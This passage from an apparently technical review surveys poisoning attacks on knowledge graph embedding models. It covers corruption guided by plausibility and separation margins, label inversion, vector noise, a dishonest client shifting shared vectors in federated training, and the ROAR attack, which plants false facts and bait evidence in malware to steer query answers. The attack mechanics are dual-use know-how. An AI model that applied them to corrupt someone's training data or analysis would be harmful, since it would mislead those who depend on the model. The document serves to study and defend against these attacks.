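| Keci | 11.7 / 13.3 | 13.1 / 16.0 | 9.3 / 11.8 | 7.0 / 13.5 | 7.9 / 13.0 |
| RotatE | 6.5 / 8.5 | 10.1 / 6.3 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 5.2 / 9.0 | 6.9 / 14.6 |
| MuRE | 9.3 / 11.8 | 15.1 / 18.0 | 7.0 / 9.9 | 9.6 / 9.3 | 13.5 / 16.5 |

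The median gap between the two figures is 3.2 percentage points. Random corruption, which doesn't use the scores, usually causes more than half of the damage.

The largest loss in the table, 44.5% for DualE on WN18RR, is hard to interpret. Random corruption alone caused a 30.9% loss. The loss from the worst bin was 37.7% at a 2% budget but only 32.4% at 4%, although corrupting twice as many triples should not do less harm. Random corruption caused losses of 1.3% and 18.2% at those budgets. An average over six runs can vary this way if training collapses in some of them, in which case the 44.5% partly measures how fragile DualE is on this graph.

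For RotatE on UMLS, random corruption did more damage (10.1%) than corrupting even the worst bin (6.3%). This is odd because a random draw takes triples from all ten bins. If every corrupted triple added its own fixed amount of damage, random corruption would do about as much harm as the average bin and never more than the worst one. Random corruption also did more damage than any bin at the 4% corruption level (6.1% against 5.0%), so the result may not be chance. False triples might harm RotatE more when they are spread through the whole graph than when they replace triples of one kind.

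### Why plausibility is not influence

In the dense graphs (KINSHIP, UMLS and FB15k-237), the largest losses tend to come from the middle-to-high bins, often Q7 to Q9. In the sparse graphs (NELL-995-h100 and WN18RR), they come more often from the lower half of the bins.

Memariani and colleagues explain this by separating a triple's plausibility, which is how well it fits the trained vectors, from its influence, which is how much the model's rankings would change if the triple were different. Influence depends on what other evidence the graph contains.

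In a dense graph, corrupting a triple with a low score changes little, because many other triples have had more influence on the vectors. Corrupting a triple with a very high score often changes little too, because many similar triples support the same pattern and remain after the edit. Triples that score just below the top are more useful targets, because the model has learned from them but fewer other triples support them.

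In a sparse graph, a triple may score low because its entity is rare and the model has had little data from which to learn that entity's vector. Editing such a triple can still have a large influence. Suppose a town appears in only two triples, and the model gives both low scores. Corrupting one removes half of what the model could learn about the town and may also attach a false fact to it.

This account fits both the results and the Einstein example, in which nine genuine facts held a vector in place far better than one. However, the experiments did not measure support directly. A test would compare triples with equal scores but different numbers of related triples, and Memariani and colleagues leave such a structural analysis to later work. Each corruption also removes a true triple and adds a false one, so the bin results cannot show whether the removal or the addition causes the harm.

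### The worst of ten

The control figure in each cell comes from one way of choosing triples, while the attack figure is the largest of ten. That favours the attack even if the scores are useless. Suppose the true drop in MRR is 10% for every bin and for the control, and chance moves each six-run average with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest of the ten bin averages will be about 11.5%. The control will still average 10%, so the attack will appear about 1.5 points stronger.

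Counting how often the worst bin beats the control doesn't help much either. The worst bin did so in 115 of the 120 combinations of graph, model and budget. If the bins and the control were all equivalent, it would still do so in about 109, because the control would be the largest of the eleven figures one time in eleven.

Statisticians call this effect the winner's curse. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, studied it in public rankings of language models. They chose the leading model using half of a benchmark's tasks and scored it again on the other half. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the leader's score was off by 2.38 percentage points. The bin experiment could use the same check by picking the worst bin on three seeds and measuring its damage on the other three. This would also better match a real attack, since an attacker has to choose a bin before seeing any test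 results.

The bias may be smaller than a simple formula predicts, because the ten bins share seeds and test facts, and any error they all have in common cancels when they are compared. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of automated model selection, found a bias of 0.27 points of accuracy, where a formula that assumes independent errors gave an upper limit of 1.30. Shared test data explained part of that difference.

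The control results roughly indicate how noisy these averages are. More corruption should do more damage, and in 37 of the 40 combinations of graph and model, the control's loss rises with each increase in the budget. Selection among equal bins is therefore unlikely to explain a gap as wide as TransH's on KINSHIP, 20.6% against 5.9%. The results are less reliable for the three exceptions, which are DistMult and DualE on NELL-995-h100 and Keci on FB15k-237. DistMult's control loss rises from 0.2% to 5.3% and then falls to 2.9%, so chance could account for much of its nine-point gap at the 6% budget.

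Memariani and colleagues also ran a paired t-test for each bin. The test takes the difference between bin and control for each of the six seeds and checks whether the average difference is large compared with its variation. This guards against mistaking one unusual run for a real effect. It does not correct for the greater chance of a false positive when testing ten bins, and the paper mentions no adjustment for this.

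Five graphs, eight models, three budgets and ten bins make 1,200 comparisons. With a two-sided threshold of 0.05, about 30 bins would appear significantly worse than the control even if none were. The ten tests in each setting also share the same control runs, so if those runs happen to do little damage, several bins can appear significantly worse at once.

The location of the significant results is better evidence. If they were due to chance, they would be spread evenly over the bins, but they cluster in the upper half for the three dense graphs and lower down for the two sparse ones. The scores therefore seem to contain information about where edits do damage, though the table probably overstates how much an attacker would gain from it.

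### Measuring a triple against its rivals

Sorting all the triples by raw score has a weakness that *Mind The Margins* addresses. Scores for different relations need not be on the same scale, so a score of 6 may be excellent for one question and poor for another. The paper therefore compares each tail only with other candidates for the same head and relation. The separation margin of a training triple is

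Sep(h, r, t) = f(h, r, t) − b(h, r)

where b(h, r) is the 99th percentile of the scores f(h, r, e) over all entities e that do not complete (h, r) to a training triple. In other words, 99% of the rivals score at or below b.

Suppose Ulm scores 4.0 as Einstein's birthplace and the 99th percentile of its rivals' scores is 3.2, so the margin is 0.8. Suppose physics scores 6.0 as his field of work, but the 99th percentile of its rivals' scores is 6.5, so the margin is −0.5. The physics triple then has a higher raw score than the Ulm triple but a lower margin.

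A correct tail with a small positive margin may still rank below 100th in FB15k-237, because the graph has 14,541 entities and roughly 145 rivals can score above the boundary. A low margin can also come from gaps in the graph rather than poor learning. When a question has many correct answers, any that are missing from the graph count as rivals and raise the boundary.

Memariani and colleagues sorted the training triples by margin and tested five methods that each deleted triples from a different part of the list. The "lowest" method deleted as many triples from the bottom as the budget allowed, and the "highest" method did the same from the top. The other three each deleted evenly spaced triples from one band, either 20% to 40%, 40% to 60%, or 60% to 80% of the way up the list. A sixth method deleted triples at random.

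For additions, they combined the head and relation of a training triple with a new tail. They chose that tail either at random or from the bottom, the top or one of three middle regions of the rival scores. The budgets for both kinds of edit were 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10%.

The experiments used all eight models except QMult and DualE. They added two graphs to the earlier five: Nations, which describes relations between 14 countries, and CoDEx-S, a small extract from Wikidata. Combining seven graphs, six models, five budgets, six methods and two kinds of edit gives 2,520 settings. A second set of 2,520 used surrogate models to choose the edits, and 42 clean runs brought the total to 5,082.

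### Deleting the middle and adding the top

Deleting triples with intermediate margins usually did the most damage. Memariani and colleagues explain this much as they explain the result for the bins. Triples with very low margins have had little influence on the rankings, and those with very high margins have plenty of support elsewhere. Triples in between affect the model and are harder to replace.

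The evidence for this is less complete than in the bin experiment. The tables report only the most damaging method in each setting, so they give no random-deletion result to compare with the margin-guided ones. Three of the six methods delete from the middle bands, so if all six were equivalent, a middle band would still do the most damage half of the time, and random deletion would do so one time in six. The paper describes the patterns as "most often" and "only rarely" without giving counts, so it is hard to say how far they depart from these rates.

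"Intermediate" also refers to a position in the model's own list, so its meaning changes from model to model. DistMult's average margin is positive on all seven graphs, but RotatE's is negative on six of them, so many of RotatE's middle triples probably score below the boundary. The claim that the model has learned its middle triples well is less convincing for RotatE on those six graphs.

The most damaging additions usually had low margins, meaning that the model already rated the new tail as implausible. Adding tails with the highest margins often raised accuracy instead. At the 10% budget, the best additions improved DistMult's MRR by 11.4% on CoDEx-S and TransH's by 18.2% on Nations. Knowledge graphs are incomplete, so a tail that the model rates highly may belong to a true fact missing from the graph. Training on such triples resembles self-training, in which a model learns from its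 own most confident predictions.

Some of the improvement could come from test facts added to the training graph. The procedure rejects a new triple if it is already in that graph, but the paper describes no check against the test set. Test facts are the kind of true, unrecorded triples that a good model ranks near the top, so the procedure could have selected some of them. Removing test facts from the candidates would show how much of the gain remains.

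These results also complicate a suggestion in the bin paper. Memariani and colleagues propose that an attacker could replace a triple with a false, high-scoring one, which would look plausible to anyone checking the graph. Such additions seem to do the least harm to overall accuracy and sometimes improve it, so an attacker may have to accept less damage to make false triples look plausible. The rule-guided additions of Zhao and colleagues may offer a way around this, since their false triples support one another.

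### Choosing edits without the victim's scores

In the other half of the margin experiment, several surrogate models each compute a margin for every triple. Because their scales differ, the attacker converts each model's margins to percentile ranks and averages the ranks. Triples near the bottom of the combined list are those the surrogates consistently separate poorly from competing triples. The attacker then draws edits from the same five regions.

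The table gives the largest loss of MRR, in per cent, among the six ways of deleting 10% of the training triples.

| Model | FB15k-237: victim's scores | FB15k-237: surrogates | WN18RR: victim's scores | WN18RR: surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 17.1 | 22.4 | 17.9 | 30.6 |
| ComplEx | 11.2 | 17.6 | 22.3 | 32.8 |
| Keci | 60.9 | 60.9 | 37.3 | 33.2 |
| MuRE | 14.0 | 9.9 | 21.5 | 27.3 |
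| TransH | 7.1 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 17.0 |
| RotatE | 18.0 | 13.1 | 18.1 | 17.4 |

The surrogates' choices did more damage in seven of the twelve cases and less in four. Averaging several models may give a steadier estimate of which triples matter than one model's scores. If so, hiding the scores would do little to protect an organisation whose training graph is public. The comparison would be a weaker test of whether secrecy helps if the surrogates included a model of the same type as the victim.

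The surrogates also chose better additions in some cases. On WN18RR, additions based on the victim's own scores never raised the MRR of Keci, MuRE, TransH or RotatE by more than 0.8%. With surrogates, the best gains were 8.4% for Keci, 8.7% for TransH and 7.5% for RotatE. This may be because a model gains little from training on what it already predicts, while other models can supply facts it missed.

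### One run per setting

The paper reports 5,082 experiments, the same as the number of settings, so each setting was run with only one seed, and it gives no measure of spread. Keci's losses on FB15k-237 are as erratic when deletions are based on its own scores as when they are chosen with surrogate models. The largest losses were 10.1%, 7.8%, 23.7%, 12.3% and 60.9% as the budget rose from 2% to 10%. Since none of the six deletions at the 8% budget caused a loss above 12.3%, deleting another 2% of the triples is unlikely to have caused a loss of 60.9%.

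The same 60.9%, and the same 10.1% at the smallest budget, appear when surrogates choose the deletions. Random deletion is the only method that ignores the scores, so only its result should be identical in both halves of the experiment. Most likely, a single random-deletion run went badly wrong and ranked first in both tables. If so, the largest loss in the paper has nothing to do with separation margins. Even with six seeds in the bin experiment, Keci's control loss on this graph fell from 11.9% to 9.3% as the budget rose from 4% to 6%.

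A poor clean run can also distort results, because every loss or gain for a given graph and model is measured against it. For MuRE on NELL-995-h100, none of the six ways of deleting 4% of the triples lowered MRR, whether the margins came from the victim or the surrogates. Additions raised it by up to 12.2%. MuRE's clean run may have scored unusually low, which would hide the damage from deletions and exaggerate the benefit of additions. This is more likely than MuRE not needing the deleted triples.

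Such accidents are probably uncommon. In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) trained models on clean graphs with five different seeds. The standard deviation of MRR was usually about 1% of its value or less, though it reached 12% for RotatE on WN18RR. When the deviation is around 1%, one run is enough to detect a loss of 15%, but not to tell which of two neighbouring bands does more harm if their losses differ by only a percentage point or two.

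## What happens when labels, vectors or shared updates are altered instead of the graph?

The attacks in the previous sections change the graph before training begins. The training program then turns the graph into labels and vectors, and an attacker who can interfere with the program can corrupt either directly. Kapoor and colleagues measured the damage from random corruption at each point. In the 2024 version of their paper, they called these attacks "non-adversarial" because the attacker picks no particular fact and doesn't search for the most harmful change. In the conference version, *Robustness Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models Under Non-targeted Attacks* (Kapoor, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), they switched to "non-targeted", which is a better name because the attacker still intends harm. The results below come from the 2024 version.

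### Three ways to corrupt a training example

The models in these experiments train on pairs (h, r), each with a label vector that has a 1 or a 0 for every entity in the graph. In a graph the size of WN18RR, the label vector for (Einstein, born in) would have a 1 for Ulm and a 0 for each of the other 40,942 entities.

The program adjusts the model after each mini-batch of 1,024 examples. The attacker corrupts a share k of the examples in one of three ways.

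- Replace the head or the relation with a random one, as a coin toss decides. (Einstein, born in) might become (Laplace, born in) or (Einstein, capital of). The label vector stays the same, so in the first case the model learns that Laplace was born in Ulm. Kapoor and colleagues call this graph perturbation, although it changes the mini-batch and not the stored graph.
- Invert the label vector, so that every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 becomes a 0. The model then learns that Einstein was born in every entity except Ulm.
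- Add random noise to the vector of the head or the relation, again by coin toss. The noise comes from an even distribution, but the paper does not give its range.

Kapoor and colleagues tested DistMult, ComplEx, QMult, MuRE and Keci on UMLS, KINSHIP, FB15k-237, NELL-995-h100 and WN18RR. They set k to 1%, 2%, 4%, 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. Every model trained for 100 passes through the data and had 32 real numbers per vector.

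### Labels, then vectors, then the graph

The table shows roughly how much corruption it took to lower MRR.

| What the attacker corrupts | UMLS and KINSHIP | FB15k-237 and WN18RR | NELL-995-h100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head or relation | Clear decline at 32% and 64% | Decline starts earlier, at 8% for MuRE and Keci on FB15k-237 | Little or no effect |
| Vectors | Decline from 1% or 2% | Decline from 16% | Decline from 16% |
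| Labels | Steep decline at higher rates | MRR close to 0 at 0.1% | MRR close to 0 at 0.1% |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that label corruption does the most damage, followed by vector noise and then changes to heads and relations. On the two small graphs, however, light vector noise did more harm than light label corruption. The smallest ratio listed in the paper's settings is 1%, so the result for 0.1% of labels must come from an additional run that the paper does not describe.

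To explain the exception, Kapoor and colleagues suggest that models of larger graphs have "broader" embedding spaces, in which a given amount of noise has less effect. A simpler explanation is that these models get more updates in which to recover. The attacker adds noise before each pass through the data. KINSHIP has 104 entities and 25 relations, which gives at most 2,600 entity-relation pairs, so its model makes at most three updates per pass, while models of the larger graphs probably make dozens. Training on KINSHIP with smaller mini-batches would test this explanation.

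### When corruption helped

Replacing a few heads and relations raised accuracy for DistMult on UMLS and for every model except MuRE on NELL-995-h100. Scores on the validation facts showed a similar pattern. Kapoor and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, meaning that a little noise stops a model from memorising its training examples, so it does better on facts it has not seen. That is plausible for a graph as sparse as NELL-995-h100, but QMult's results there also varied a lot from seed to seed, so part of its gain could be luck.

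The small effect of heavy corruption on NELL-995-h100 is harder to explain, because the same five models lost between 2.9% and 9.6% of their MRR when Memariani and colleagues randomly corrupted just 6% of that graph's triples. The likely reason is that Memariani and colleagues edited the graph itself, so every training pass included the same false triples and lacked the same true ones, while Kapoor and colleagues corrupted mini-batches. If Kapoor and colleagues' program draws new examples to corrupt each time, as their description implies, the model trains on each example intact in about 36 of the 100 passes even at k = 64%. Differences between the two groups' training settings may also explain some of the gap. Either way, the mini-batch results probably understate the damage that the same percentage of lasting edits to a graph would do.

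### Why one inverted label vector does so much

If a pair has one correct tail, inverting its label vector removes one true fact and adds a false one for every other entity. In WN18RR, this adds 40,942 false facts to a training set of 86,835 triples, so 32% of the facts the model learns as true are false. The same calculation gives very different results for the other graphs.

| Graph | Training triples | False facts from one inverted vector | False share of all positive labels |
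|---|---|---|---|
| KINSHIP | 8,544 | 103 | 1.2% |
| UMLS | 5,216 | 134 | 2.5% |
| FB15k-237 | 272,115 | 14,540 | 5.1% |
| NELL-995-h100 | 50,314 | 22,410 | 30.8% |
| WN18RR | 86,835 | 40,942 | 32.0% |

More generally, let |E| be the number of entities and m the average number of correct tails per pair. If the attacker inverts a share k of the label vectors, then

false positives / true positives = k(|E| − m) / ((1 − k)m)

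The ratio grows with the number of entities and shrinks as m, the number of correct tails per pair, rises. In KINSHIP, m is at least 8,544 / 2,600, or about 3.3, so inverting 1% of the vectors adds at most 0.31 false facts for each true one. In WN18RR, inverting 1% would add about 200 for each true one, even if m were as high as 2.

Kapoor and colleagues make the same argument with totals. They calculate that 0.1% of the labels amounts to 3.5 million false triples in WN18RR and 3.9 million in FB15k-237. These figures are too high because they multiply the number of entities by 0.1% of the triples instead of 0.1% of the label vectors, of which there are fewer. Even with the correct count, 0.1% would add almost three false facts for each true one in FB15k-237 if its pairs had five correct tails on average.

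The loss function explains how such errors spread. For the loss given in the first section, the derivative with respect to the score f is σ(f) − y, which determines how strongly a label pushes the score up or down. Once a model has learned to score wrong tails low, σ(f) is near 0 for them, so a correct label of 0 barely moves the score, while a false label of 1 pushes it up at nearly full strength. At k = 0.1%, a mini-batch of 1,024 examples contains about one inverted label vector. On WN18RR, that vector produces 40,942 strong pushes, each on a different entity's embedding. The true answers in the other 1,023 examples may produce only one or two thousand, and those weaken as the model learns.

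The number of false facts still does not fully explain why MRR fell almost to 0. If the program draws new vectors to invert in each mini-batch, a correct tail is labeled true in 99.9% of the examples and a wrong tail in only 0.1%. A model that could average over enough examples would still rank the correct tail first. These models apparently could not, with 32 numbers per vector, 100 training passes and a fairly high learning rate of 0.1. Models trained with a lower learning rate or for more passes might withstand the same corruption better, but Kapoor and colleagues did not vary the training settings.

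The ordering of the three surfaces therefore depends on how the experiment measures corruption. Replacing the head in 1% of the examples makes about 1% of the positive labels false, while inverting 1% of the label vectors can make nearly all the positive labels false. An attacker who swaps entities in WN18RR would have to corrupt 47% of the triples to add as many false facts as a single inverted vector does. Vector noise has no natural equivalent, since its effect depends on its size relative to the vectors. A fairer comparison would fix the number of false labels. For example, moving a single 1 to another position in the label vector has the same effect as replacing the tail of one triple. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that label-flipping attacks from other areas of machine learning do not carry over directly to knowledge graphs.

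### What access each corruption needs

Mini-batches and label vectors exist only while the training program runs. Someone who can only edit a public graph would have to delete Einstein's birthplace and add more than 40,000 false ones to imitate an inverted label vector. A simple limit on edits would prevent this.

Changing the vectors requires write access to the training program's memory or to the stored model. Kapoor and colleagues cite attacks on other neural networks that flip individual bits of the weights in memory. But an attacker with that much control could overwrite the model or make it give a chosen answer, and would have no need for random noise. The label and vector experiments are therefore more useful as tests of faults in training, such as a bug that inverts labels.

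Vectors can also change after training. In *New publication at ESWC 2026* (2026), the Bio-Ontology Research Group lists compression, noise added for privacy, continual updates and deliberate manipulation as causes, and reports a way of training models to tolerate such changes. Kapoor and colleagues add their noise during training, so later training can repair some of the damage, which is not possible once training has finished.

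### Training together without pooling graphs

Federated embedding systems accept vectors from outsiders by design. Companies and banks often hold graphs that mention the same entities, but privacy law or commercial interest prevents them from sharing those graphs. Federated embedding lets them train together without doing so. *Quantifying and Defending against Privacy Threats on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure, in which each graph owner is a "client" of a central server.

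1. Each client trains entity and relation vectors on its own graph for a few passes.
2. It sends the entity vectors to the server and keeps its triples and relation vectors to itself.
3. The server combines the vectors that different clients have sent for the same entity, typically by averaging them, and sends the results to all clients.
4. The clients continue training from the new vectors, and the cycle repeats until the vectors settle.

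A dishonest client can't add a triple to another client's graph. However, it can influence the vectors from which the other client continues its training. The Einstein example from the first section shows how. Suppose three clients have facts about Einstein and the server takes a plain average. The two honest clients send (1, 0), which fits their facts. The attacker wants the average to be (1.4, 0), because TransE then ranks Munich above Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. If u is the first number in the vector that the attacker sends, then

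(1 + 1 + u) / 3 = 1.4, so u = 2.2

and the server passes (1.4, 0) to everyone. With N clients who otherwise agree, moving the average by δ takes an upload that differs from the others by Nδ. The same shift would take an upload of (5, 0) among ten clients, which is both harder to hide and further from anything that honest training would produce.

The victim then continues training on its own facts, which still fit best when the vector is at (1, 0). This training moves the vector back toward that point, so the attacker has to push it away again in the next round. The more facts the victim has about Einstein, the more strongly its training counteracts the attack.

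### What the attacker has to find out first

In this example the attacker knew what the others had sent. Hu and colleagues show that a client can work this out. If b is the average that comes back from the server and u is the client's own upload, the average of the other clients' vectors is

(N × b − u) / (N − 1)

which in the example gives (3 × 1.4 − 2.2) / 2 = 1, the first number in the honest clients' vector. With only two clients, the formula reveals the other client's vector exactly. A client can also tell which of its entities others hold, because only those vectors come back changed.

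The victim's relation vectors stay private, but the attacking client's own relation vectors approximate them better as training goes on. Hu and colleagues combined these with the entity vectors to guess whether the victim's graph contains a given triple. In a more aggressive version, the client also alters the vectors it uploads to learn more. In a third attack, a curious server subtracts the head's vector from the tail's for every pair of entities. In a model like TransE, pairs linked by the same relation have similar differences, which form tight clusters, while the differences for unrelated pairs scatter. The server then uses a public graph on the same subject to work out which relation a pair has.

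These attacks succeeded 83.1% of the time on average. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single triple, reduced this to 59.4%. Hu and colleagues tested this defence only against attempts to infer triples. The defence might also hinder a poisoner who needs the same information, but it does not stop a dishonest client from sending false vectors.

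### Planting a false fact in another owner's model

In *Poisoning Attack on Federated Knowledge Graph Embedding*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2024) used this channel to make a victim predict specific false facts. The attacker is one of the clients and never sees the victim's graph. The attack has three stages.

First, the attacker infers which relations the victim's graph contains, since a false fact with a relation that the victim doesn't use would be pointless. Next, it makes up false triples with those relations and uses them to train a shadow model, a private copy used only to prepare the attack. The shadow model produces entity vectors that make the false facts look true. Finally, the attacker sends poisoned vectors to the server in each round and adjusts the shadow model between rounds. Zhou and colleagues call this dynamic poisoning, and they also implemented a version with a fixed model.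 The example above suggests that adjustment would help because the victim's own training undoes part of each poisoned update, and the attacker can respond to what remains.

The attack had a 100% success rate against TransE on WN18RR, while accuracy on the original link-prediction task hardly changed. Zhou and colleagues also report high success rates for other models.

The 100% result comes from conditions that favour the attacker. WN18RR is sparse, and dividing it among clients leaves each with even fewer facts per entity. The experiment uses three clients, so the attacker supplies up to a third of each average. In a federation of a hundred clients with dense graphs, one attacker would have much less influence over widely shared entities. It could still be effective against an entity that only it and the victim hold, because it supplies half of that entity's average.

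A targeted attack can be expected to have a small side effect, so a client that checks only its overall accuracy would miss the attack. A server might notice it by comparing the vectors that different clients send for the same entity, since an upload of (2.2, 0) would stand out among several of (1, 0). But honest clients can also send different vectors because they have different facts about the entity, and an attacker who moves the vector gradually can stay closer to the range of those honest differences.

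### Lowering accuracy for everyone

Zhou and colleagues chose particular false facts, so their results do not show how much a dishonest client could lower accuracy across the federation. The closest evidence comes from federated recommenders, which train on users' data without collecting it. *Untargeted Attack Against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings* presents an attack that corrupts item vectors to degrade recommendations in general, and also proposes a defence. Earlier attacks mostly tried to promote chosen items, and existing untargeted methods either did not apply to federated recommenders or did little damage.

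A similar attack on federated knowledge graph embeddings seems feasible, because the attacker can send bad vectors for every entity it shares with others. Kapoor and colleagues' results give only a rough idea of the effect. On the larger graphs, their models tolerated vector noise until it reached about 16% of the training examples, but that noise was not averaged with honest participants' vectors or designed to do harm.

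Newer attacks in federated graph learning, a neighbouring field, involve several dishonest clients or more than one kind of data. Clients in this field usually train a shared neural network that classifies graphs or their nodes. *Hide and Find* (2026) describes an attack in which each malicious client first learns small changes to make to its own training data. Through the normal averaging, these changes plant a hidden weakness in the shared model. The malicious clients later combine their perturbations into one input that exploits the weakness. They need only their own data and the shared model's parameters, which every client receives. *Towards Robust Text-Attributed Federated Graph Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on graphs whose nodes carry text, which changes both the links and the numerical representation of the text. The paper's defence trains each client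 on adversarial examples and changes how the server combines updates. On five datasets, the attack substantially lowered performance and the defence consistently improved robustness.

Neither method transfers directly to federated embedding, where clients share a table of entity vectors rather than network weights. Hu and colleagues note that TransE has about two million parameters on FB15k-237 when each vector has 128 numbers. An attacker who wants to change what the model predicts about Einstein can alter only the 128 numbers in his vector, whereas changing a weight in a shared network can affect its output for every input.

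## Can false facts change the answers to multi-step queries?

Link prediction fills one gap in one triple, but many useful questions take several steps. To answer "Which drug treats a disease that causes both fever and cough?", a program has to find the diseases that cause fever and those that cause cough, keep the ones on both lists, and look up their drugs. In logical notation, the task is to find a drug D such that, for some disease X,

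symptomOf(fever, X) ∧ symptomOf(cough, X) ∧ treatedBy(X, D)

Fever and cough are the query's anchors, and X is a variable. An ordinary database search could answer the query if the graph were complete, but one missing triple can make it miss the right drug, and the search grows exponentially with the size of the query. Query-embedding methods instead carry out the steps on vectors. They turn the whole query into a point or region in the vector space and return the nearest entities.

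### Answering a query with boxes

*Query2box* (Ren, Hu and Leskovec, 2020) represents a set of entities as a box with a centre and an offset, which is half the box's width in each dimension. An anchor is a box of zero width. The method needs two main operations.

- A relation step adds the relation's centre to the box's centre and the relation's offset to the box's offset. The box moves and usually grows, since one disease can have many drugs.
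- An intersection takes a weighted average of the boxes' centres, with weights chosen by a small neural network. Its offset is the smallest of the boxes' offsets multiplied by a learned number between 0 and 1, so the new box is smaller than any of them.

An entity's distance from the final box is

distance = (distance outside the box) + α × (distance from the centre, up to the edge)

where α is less than 1, so differences inside the box count for less.

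In a one-dimensional example, suppose fever lies at 1 and cough at 3, and symptomOf has centre 4 and offset 2. The relation step turns fever into a box from 3 to 7 and cough into a box from 5 to 9. With equal weights and a shrinking factor of 0.5, their intersection runs from 5 to 7. If treatedBy has centre 10 and offset 1, the final box runs from 14 to 18 and has centre 16. A drug at 16 has distance 0. A drug at 19 lies 1 outside the box, so with α = 0.2 its distance is 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.4.

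Suppose false facts move fever from 1 to 5 and nothing else changes. The final box then runs from 16 to 20. The correct drug now has distance 0.4 and the wrong one 0.2, so the wrong drug ranks first. Fever moves by 4 but the box moves by only 2, because cough, which has not moved, makes up half of the average. With a third, unaffected symptom of equal weight, the box would move by 1.33 and the correct drug would still rank first.

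### How errors travel along a chain

Even a model that has not been attacked makes small errors at each step of a query, and these can add up. Guu, Miller and Liang (2015), in *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space*, illustrate this with Abraham Lincoln's son Tad. TransE finds Tad's grandparents by adding the vector for "parent" to his vector twice. Suppose Tad is at 0 and "parent" is 1, but training has left his father at 1.2 and his grandfather at 2.4. The model misses the father by 0.2 and the grandfather by 0.4. Training on single facts can leave such gaps because the loss that Guu and colleagues used falls to zero once the right answer outscores the wrong ones by a fixed margin.

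On multi-step Freebase queries, DistMult trained on single facts did about as well as guessing, even though every fact on the path was in the training graph. On average, it ranked the correct answer above only 49.3% of the wrong candidates. Training on whole paths raised this figure to 84.5%.

How poisoning adds to these errors depends on which vector it shifts. In TransE, a shift in the anchor's vector shifts the answer by the same amount, however long the chain. A shift in a relation's vector is added each time the query uses that relation, so an error of 0.2 in "parent" becomes 0.6 for great-grandparents. With box embeddings, each relation step can also enlarge the box, which lets in more wrong answers.

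### What the attacker wants and knows

Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, attacked query-embedding systems with a method called ROAR, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference. The attacker first chooses a pattern, such as

BusyBox → targeted by → some malware → mitigated by → answer

where BusyBox is a software package common in small devices. The attack should affect every query that contains this pattern and leave all others alone. Xi and colleagues tested two goals. One is to force a chosen answer, such as "reset the credentials", which is useless against some of the malware that targets BusyBox. The other is to make the correct answer disappear, whatever replaces it.

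They call an attack a "backdoor" if it forces a chosen answer and "targeted" if it only causes errors. Xi, Pang and colleagues (2021) called these same goals "targeted" and "untargeted" in an earlier version of the work, *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*. Both goals concern chosen queries, so neither is untargeted in the sense used for Zhao and colleagues' attack.

The attacker has a surrogate graph containing 70% of the victim's facts in the cyber-security experiments and 50% in the others. The attacker also knows the type of embedding, such as boxes, but not the design of the victim's networks or the queries used to train them. Xi and colleagues made each surrogate by randomly removing facts from the victim's graph, so it contains nothing that the victim's graph lacks. A surrogate collected from public sources would probably match the victim's graph less closely.

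### From a desired vector to false facts

One route into the system is to poison the sources of the graph, for example with false threat reports. The attacker trains a surrogate system, samples queries with and without the pattern, and looks for entity vectors that minimise

average distance of attacked queries from a* + λ × average distance of other queries from their correct answers

where a* is the chosen answer and λ sets the balance between success and stealth. The attacker adjusts only the vectors of the pattern's anchors and their neighbours. If any wrong answer will do, the attacker instead pushes the attacked queries away from their correct answers.

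The attacker cannot write these vectors into the victim's model, so the next step is to find facts that would produce them. For each adjusted entity v, ROAR tries every relation r and every entity v′ outside the adjusted group, and computes

fit(v, r, v′) = −(distance between v′ and the point reached from v by step r)

In the fever example, the attacker wants to move fever to 5. A symptomOf step from 5 leads to 9, so the attacker picks a disease near 9 and adds the false fact that fever is a symptom of it. When the owners retrain the model, this fact pulls fever towards 5. By default, the attacker adds the 100 best-fitting facts. Each must look plausible, meaning that its relation already links entities of the same two categories somewhere in the graph.

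### Misguiding the query

The other route changes the query and leaves the graph as it is. A security analyst builds a query from what a piece of malware does, so an attacker who writes the malware can add behaviour for the analyst to notice. Suppose the analyst asks how to stop malware that targets BusyBox and permanently disables devices, and the attacker wants the answer to be "reset the credentials". ROAR starts from that answer and works backwards through the surrogate graph. It finds Miori, a malware program that a credential reset does stop, and then remote code execution, an attack that Miori launches. If the attacker makes the malware perform remote code execution too, the analyst adds it to the query, which moves the result towards "reset the credentials".

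Xi and colleagues call these added conditions bait evidence and allow two per query by default. ROAR selects the conditions that would bring the intersection closest to the desired answer, and never removes a real one. However, the algorithm needs the user's query as an input, and under the threat model the attacker does not know what users will ask. A malware author can guess much of the query from the program's behaviour, but in the medical case someone would have to falsify a patient's symptoms or test results. The experiments also change queries directly, without checking that an attacker could build the extra behaviour into a working program.

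ROAR combines the routes by alternating between them. It chooses false facts, updates the surrogate system, chooses bait for the updated system, and repeats until the choices stop changing.

### The systems under attack

The experiments cover cyber-threat hunting, medical decisions, and two general graphs.

| Domain | Source of the graph | Entities | Facts | Victim model | Clean MRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
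| Cyber-threat hunting | Vulnerability reports, MITRE ATT&CK, National Vulnerability Database | 178,000 | 996,000 | Query2Box | 0.98 (vulnerability), 0.95 (mitigation) |
| Medical decisions | DrugBank, GNBR, Hetionet | 85,000 | 5,646,000 | GQE | 0.76 (diagnosis), 0.71 (treatment) |
| General facts | Freebase | 15,000 | 620,000 | KG2E | 0.56 |
| Word meanings | WordNet | 41,000 | 93,000 | KG2E | 0.75 |

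GQE, from *Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (2018), represents a query as a single point. KG2E represents entities as bell-shaped probability distributions. Xi and colleagues label the WordNet graph WN18, but its 11 relations and 93,000 facts match those of WN18RR.

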